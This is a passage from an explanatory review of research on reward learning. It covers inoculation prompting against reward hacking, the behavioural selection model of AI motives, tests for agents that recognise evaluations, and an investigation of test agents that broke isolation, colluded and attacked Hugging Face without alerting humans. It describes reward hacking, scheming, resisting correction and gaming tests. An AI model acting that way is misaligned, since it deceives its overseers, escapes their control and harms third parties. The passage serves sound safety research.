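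They suggest that the prompt works by making the undesired trait less surprising. In the policy-gradient calculation for an agent that chooses between left and right, an action with a probability of 0.50 got a push of 0.50. If a prompt had already raised the probability to 0.95, the push would have been 0.05. Because the prompt already makes the trait likely, there is less need to change how the model behaves in general.

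An experiment with invented personas supports this explanation. The researchers taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation after the model had learned the association, but not before.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four undesired behaviours in small models: hard-coding answers to tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' mistakes, and writing abusive replies. In the coding task, every training example hard-coded the test answers. With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

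Inoculation prompts usually worked better if they strongly elicited the behaviour from the model before fine-tuning. In four cases, the correlation between elicitation strength and effectiveness across prompts was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, which used a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, no prompt elicited any hacking before fine-tuning, yet inoculation still worked. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during fine-tuning, since every example of hacking in its training data came with a request to hack.

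The exact wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for reducing agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to elicit the trait they describe, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still showed broad misalignment when prompted with "You write insecure code", even though that prompt never appeared in training and doesn't ask for malice.

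### Changing the prompt between answering and training

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training answers, so a prompt that requests hacking also makes hacks more common in training. Wichers and colleagues suggested that later work could avoid this by having the model answer an ordinary prompt, then calculating the update as though the prompt had requested the undesired behaviour. Changing the prompt between answering and training is called *recontextualisation*.

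In the perfect-labels experiment, the model answered under a prompt that encouraged hacking and was then trained on those answers under a neutral prompt, so it learned to think about hacks without being asked. The proposal by Wichers and colleagues reverses this and should have the opposite effect, because the training prompt would make any hack in the data look requested. The same answers with the same labels can therefore teach a model different things depending on the prompt used in the update, and a reward schedule that lists only events and amounts does not specify that prompt.

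In a related approach, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training prompts with the kind of evaluation that produced the feedback, so the model can learn how its behaviour should change when evaluation improves. Its two experiments are deliberately small and offer only initial evidence.

Tests of inoculation in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the test code. Both exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included an extra sentence, and almost never without it. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs produced models that rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others produced models that hacked almost all the time. The prompt that protected best reduced programming performance the most. It also described the loophole explicitly, and a designer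 who knows a loophole that well could often close it instead.

Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on one Olmo model, which learned to hack with all of them. In two of their tests, misalignment rates were highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found, though the team describes its results as unclear.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises later findings that inoculation prompting only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of its effect comes from training with any fixed prompt and then removing it. The prompt's content must also matter, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse. Despite these doubts, Anthropic says in risk reports cited by the paper that it used inoculation on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

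Anthropic's result concerns whether hacking leads to other misconduct, while *Steering RL Training* measures whether the model keeps hacking. A prompt could prevent the other misconduct without stopping the hacking, as when Tan's models kept writing insecure code without becoming hostile.

### Language models and agents trained mainly by reward

Inoculation depends on what a language model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Its earlier training text describes cheating, what people think of it and what sort of character does it. Telling the model that a hack is acceptable can change what it learns from being rewarded for the hack, but only if it understands the sentence. A CoinRun agent starts with no knowledge of coins or language, so a designer can't inoculate it by telling it that running right is acceptable this time.

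The spread of misconduct probably depends on the same knowledge. In Tan's experiments, training on odd tastes in music led to misalignment although the data contained nothing harmful, so the model must already have connected the two. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular character. If so, an agent that had learned only from rewards might hack without becoming hostile in other ways. But it also wouldn't have learned the human disapproval of cheating that could restrain it.

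Other results depend less on pretraining. In CoinRun, two goals earned the same reward and the network learned the simpler one. This could happen to any learner whose training never rewards the two goals differently. The penalty calculation also holds for any agent that learns from rewards. The Qwen model almost never hacked at first but did so in most of its answers within 200 training steps, so rewards can make a behaviour common even if it was very rare after pretraining.

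It is harder to tell how much the perfect-labels result depends on pretraining. The result requires a link between considering a hack and carrying it out, which a language model may have learned from text in which people act on their reasoning. An agent that learned to reason through rewards alone would form that link only if acting on its reasoning increased its reward. Byrnes's warnings are mainly about such agents, and the closest experimental examples are still small game-playing networks that don't reason in words. None of these studies compared a pretrained model with one trained from scratch on the same reward schedule, which would directly show how much pretraining and the rewards each contribute to the outcome.

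## How to compare learned behaviour with the schedule that trained it

Two motives that lead to the same actions in every training episode earn the same return, so researchers can't tell from the return which one an agent has learned. In CoinRun, researchers trained agents to reach a coin and found out what the agents had learned only after moving the coin.

Suppose a designer removes the glass gem and trains an agent on Schedule A, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching the diamond on square 5. Each square also displays the reward for reaching it. In every episode, the diamond is the only shiny object, and its square is the only one that displays a 1. An agent that has learned to seek diamonds, one that seeks shiny objects and one that seeks reward will all go straight to square 5, so more episodes wouldn't help the designer tell them apart.

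These motives needn't be equally likely, because one may be easier for a network to learn. For example, the agent trained on yellow diagonal lines followed colour instead of shape.

To work out which motive an agent has, a designer can:

1. Record which events actually earned reward in training.
2. List the motives that would have earned it.
3. Find situations where those motives lead to different choices.
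4. Put the agent in those situations and see what it does.
5. Examine the network for representations that fit the remaining motives.

A training story like Turner's makes predictions that a designer could check in this way.

### What training actually rewarded

Learned behaviour should be compared with a record of the rewards given in training, because these can differ from what the written reward function specifies. An overseer may have mistaken glass for diamond and rewarded it, or a faulty test may have rewarded a wrong answer. The record should also include the prompts, since changing only the prompt changed what a model learned in the perfect-labels experiment.

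The comparison should also show what the agent never tried. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that many current models don't learn some of the hacks that would have earned them reward, because they never come across them in training. If a model doesn't use such a hack, that is only weak evidence that it would refuse to.

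The comparison also depends on what the agent believes about its rewards. Suppose a well-meaning coding agent loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training could make the agent want to hard-code answers, or make it believe that the developers want this. Either way, it hard-codes the next answer. The developers can distinguish the two cases by convincing the agent that they don't want hard-coded answers, because an agent that was only mistaken should then stop.

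### Which motives fit the record

The *behavioural selection model* is a method for listing candidate motives. It starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever tendencies cause an agent to act in ways that get those tendencies strengthened. A tendency counts as a motive for X if it favours actions that the agent expects to lead to X. This definition describes behaviour, so the network doesn't need to contain a separate part for each motive.

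To use the model, the designer draws a causal diagram that runs from the agent's actions, through reward, to the influence a tendency has in *deployment*, when people use the agent. In the essay's main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. The designer places each candidate motive on the diagram and asks whether an agent that pursued it would earn more reward.

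Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants the log files to show a high reward. If its best option is to pass the tests, it earns reward and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the logs without changing the reward that training uses, editing them does not reinforce the motive.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several classes of motive that could earn as much reward as possible in this simple setting:

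| Class | What the agent pursues | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or something else that closely determines which tendencies survive training | Probably continued pursuit of whatever the local incentives favour |
| Schemers | A later goal that requires influence in deployment, such as making paperclips for years | Attempts to gain long-term power |
| Kludges | A collection of narrower aims that together earn high reward | Anything from ordinary behaviour to a takeover, depending on the aims |

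The table omits the designer's intended motive because flawed rewards put it at a disadvantage. An agent that only wants to write correct programs earns less than one that also passes faulty tests and flatters the scoring model. The intended motive could still survive, since real training stops well short of the highest possible reward. A few unintended habits might also earn the missing reward while the intended motive controls most decisions.

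Reward is therefore only part of the calculation. The other part is how likely each motive was before training selected among them, and several considerations pull in different directions:

- A network may need fewer parameters for one general aim than for many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
- A great many long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme, so scheming could arise in more ways.
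- Narrow habits are quicker to compute than a chain of reasoning from a distant goal.
- A schemer that does nothing in training except pursue reward may lose its other goal through disuse.
- Human text and written instructions can make the intended motive prominent from the start.

One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. The essay doesn't weight any of these considerations, so the model lists possible goals and some reasons to suspect them, but gives no probabilities.

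Variety in training also affects which motives to consider. Varied tasks can favour general motives, as Turner acknowledged with his example of mazes and sonnets, but with only a handful of reward functions, an agent could learn a separate narrow motive for each.

### Objections to the selection model

The biggest omission is reflection, an agent's own reasoning about what it should want. Oliver Habryka, who edits the forum where the essay appeared, raised this in a comment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, accepts the point and adds that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. It also predicts that agents with lasting memories and ways to communicate will pick up motives from one another, as people do from their culture.

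The order of events in training could also matter more than the diagram suggests. An agent that is caught and penalised for a crude hack may never try that hack again, even though a subtler version would earn more reward. By the essay's own account, its model won't be much help if such accidents determine what an agent values. Turner's diamond proposal relies on early training having this kind of lasting effect.

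Another reader doubted that the classes capture what matters most, since an agent in any of them could behave well or badly in deployment. A schemer, for example, might be protecting good values. The author replied that schemers are still far more dangerous, and that even one with good values would resist correction. The same reader thought that the first dangerous systems would be far from earning the maximum reward, so their starting tendencies would matter more than selection.

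The model is also hard to test, because its definition of a motive is so broad that any behaviour fits some collection of narrow motives. The author regards this breadth as an advantage because it lets one framework cover both habits and long-term goals. But it also lets a designer explain any test result afterwards by adding another narrow motive to the kludge. The explanation is useful only if the designer commits to a list of motives before running the test.

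### Two tests in the corridor

The designer of the corridor has three candidates (diamonds, shiny things and reward), and no reason to favour any of them. In the first test, the only object is a glass gem on a square that displays 0. In the second, it's a diamond on a square that displays 0. Agents are not perfectly reliable, so the designer assumes that each one does what its motive suggests 90% of the time:

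| Motive | Chance of ignoring the glass | Chance of approaching the diamond | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shiny things | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Suppose the agent ignores the glass. Because the three motives started out equally likely, Bayes' rule divides each one's chance of producing that result by the total for all three. "Shiny things" falls to about 5%, while "diamonds" and "reward" rise to about 47% each. If the agent then approaches the unrewarded diamond, the chance that it wants diamonds becomes 0.81/0.99, or about 82%, and the other two motives fall to about 9% each.

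The calculation assigns probability only to the motives on the list. If the glass was on square 1 and the diamond on square 5, an agent that always walks right would pass both tests just as reliably as one that wants diamonds. If "walk right" were added as a fourth motive, equally likely at the start, it and "diamonds" would each end up at 45% after the tests. To tell them apart, the designer would have to run the tests again with the objects swapped.

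The 90% figures are assumptions too. An agent might approach an unrewarded diamond out of habit even if its main goal is reward, which would make the second test weaker evidence than the table indicates.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent might notice that it is in a test and do what the designer hopes to see. Suppose an agent that wants shiny things or reward has some chance of recognising each test, and then acts exactly as an agent that wants diamonds would. The same two results now mean less:

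| Chance of recognising a test | Chance that the agent wants diamonds, after both results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 33% |

In the bottom row, the designer has learned nothing. Further tests may not help. If there is a 50% chance that an agent with one of the other motives can recognise *every* test, the probability that the tested agent wants diamonds cannot rise above 50%, however many tests it passes.

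Even if the agent has a 50% chance of recognising the test, seeing it fail by approaching the glass raises the probability of "shiny things" from 33% to 71%, because an agent that knew it was being watched would have stayed away.

An agent that wants shiny things after training has a reason to hide this if it expects the designer to retrain it, but an agent that wants only reward in the current episode does not, unless the designer rewards it for passing a test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "honest test" that developers can use to exploit this difference. They make a believable offer of high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency.

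A refusal is harder to interpret, because an agent with the intended values would refuse, and so might a schemer that wants to reach deployment. One reader suggested measuring how quickly different models accept such offers, and guessed that a model Anthropic had trained to hack would accept them much more readily than most.

Retraining a model whenever it fails a test can make later tests less informative, because developers may select a model that behaves well only in tests or is better at spotting them. According to the essay, this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a scheming agent that can't reliably distinguish a test from a real opportunity may give itself away.

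### Does reward hacking mean that reward is the goal?

Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" in *Reward is not the optimization target* can also serve as a behavioural test. The tester makes the agent choose between the reward and the completed task. An agent that reliably takes the reward counts as a reward optimizer, even if it doesn't explicitly represent reward.

The designer could put the diamond at one end of the corridor, on a square that displays 0, and leave an empty square that displays 1 at the other end. An agent that wants reward goes to the empty square. An agent that goes to the diamond may want diamonds or shiny things, so this test needs to be combined with the glass test.

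Turner has since argued that a language model does not fail his test just by hacking its training tasks, because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is *specification gaming*, where the agent finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests instead of writing the program. The other is *reward optimisation*, where the agent tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner says that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

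A model that hard-codes answers might be pursuing reward, but it might also be aiming to pass the tests or to make the user think it has succeeded. Developers can distinguish these goals only by separating the reward from the tests. They could, for instance, tell the model that passing the tests won't be rewarded this time. Turner's distinction also implies that if hacking is consistent with several goals, it can't rule out reward as the goal.

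A model's written reasoning doesn't show conclusively what the model values. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what its training text says about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. He argued only against a fourth possibility, that the model values reward for its own sake.

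Turner cites Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which gave models increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, ending with a chance to modify their own reward function. The models modified it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the models having a strong desire to tamper with rewards. But an agent could care about reward and still not tamper, and Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on that kind of reward optimisation.

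He has also made a testable prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal. A system doesn't count if its developers told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. Requiring the system to try to influence the signal makes these criteria stricter than his original definition, so the prediction could come true even if some agents do put reward ahead of their tasks.

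Turner nevertheless considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He used to argue that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was. He no longer relies on that argument for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already has thoughts about earning reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen them.

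An agent with a consistent desire for reward and an agent with a collection of hacking habits could look the same in every coding task they have been given. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a much more capable agent of the first kind would look for new ways to get reward, including manipulating people or taking control. An agent of the second kind is less likely to do anything so unlike its training.

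### Looking inside the network

Evidence from a network's internal activity could help most with agents that recognise tests. An agent can choose its actions to mislead an observer, but it probably has much less control over how its individual computations look. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument, but warns that if developers train against readings of internal activity, the network may change in ways that make the readings inaccurate, even without any intention to deceive.

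The essay also suggests how to measure whether a computation matters. Researchers disable it and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

influence = Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the normal probability of action a, p′(a) is its probability with the computation disabled, and the sum is over all actions. Suppose that disabling a suspected diamond detector lowers the chance that the agent approaches a diamond from 0.9 to 0.5. The detector's influence is then about 0.51. If disabling it doesn't change how the agent responds to glass, its influence there is 0. According to the essay, simple ways of disabling part of a network may not correspond to anything meaningful.

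In an early study of this kind, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the maze experiments that had trained with cheese in the top right part of each maze. The agent headed for the cheese in some situations and for the corner in others. The researchers identified eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the location of the cheese. By editing the activity in those channels, they could partly control where the agent went.

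Because the edits changed the agent's route, they provide stronger evidence than a correlation between the channels and the cheese. The result also shows why searching for a single goal can mislead, since the network had more than one goal and represented the cheese in several places. However, the researchers could see the maze and already knew that the cheese and the corner were the likely goals, an advantage that few others will have.

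Language models are harder to interpret, and researchers have tested their methods on goals they planted themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model also exploited errors that its training had described but never taught it to exploit. A general aim explains this much better than a set of separately learned habits would.

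Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three that could study the network and its training data succeeded, using a mixture of interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. However, this exercise had a known answer to check against, which an ordinary training run doesn't provide.

*From personas to intentions*, a proposal for a science of AI motives, would combine these kinds of evidence. Developers often write a "constitution", a document that describes how a model should behave. The paper proposes using a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the constitution it in fact follows. The designer could then compare it with the written one.

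### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security problems, and had unintentionally given many of them tasks with no legitimate solution. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

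The investigators selected 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and used other AI agents to label the reasons in their written reasoning. One agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
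| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agents judged that the main reason was information about the scorer in around 60 of the 100, and solutions or records in roughly 30. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old records to find out how the scorer had treated them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also gives the scorer as the most common reason, but he was one of the investigators, so this isn't separate confirmation.

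METR didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, was also behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The sample also leaves out agents that joined earlier or later, which might have had different reasons.

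Even if every label is right, information about a scorer is useful mainly for getting something else. The agents could have wanted a passing score for themselves, success for the whole group, or reward.

The desire for a passing score explains much of what the agents did. Within hours they had found how to produce the answers that would prove success. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got an answer, so they spent days looking for ways around this check. OpenAI hadn't implemented it, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their behaviour fits the scoring rule they believed in much better than the actual one.

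The agents seem to have had a mixture of motives rather than only a wish to pass, because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. One noted in its reasoning that it would gain nothing from an experiment but chose to contribute to the shared pool anyway. The sacrifice was often small, since many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances. Another agent cancelled a similar experiment shortly before submitting its work, after estimating that the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit.

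The agents' desire to help could come from training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training from the published account.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this behaviour, because agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but they rarely stopped. The investigators found only a few agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

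The evidence does not show whether any agent wanted reward for its own sake. Finding out would require running the model again in situations where the possible motives lead to different choices. For example, if an agent learned that its passing score was already final, it would have no reason to continue if it wanted only to pass, but it might keep working for its peers if it cared about them. Nobody could run such a test during the investigation because OpenAI had shut down the main model after the attack and blocked its own researchers from using it.

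According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This would test directly whether a particular part of the schedule had produced the behaviour.
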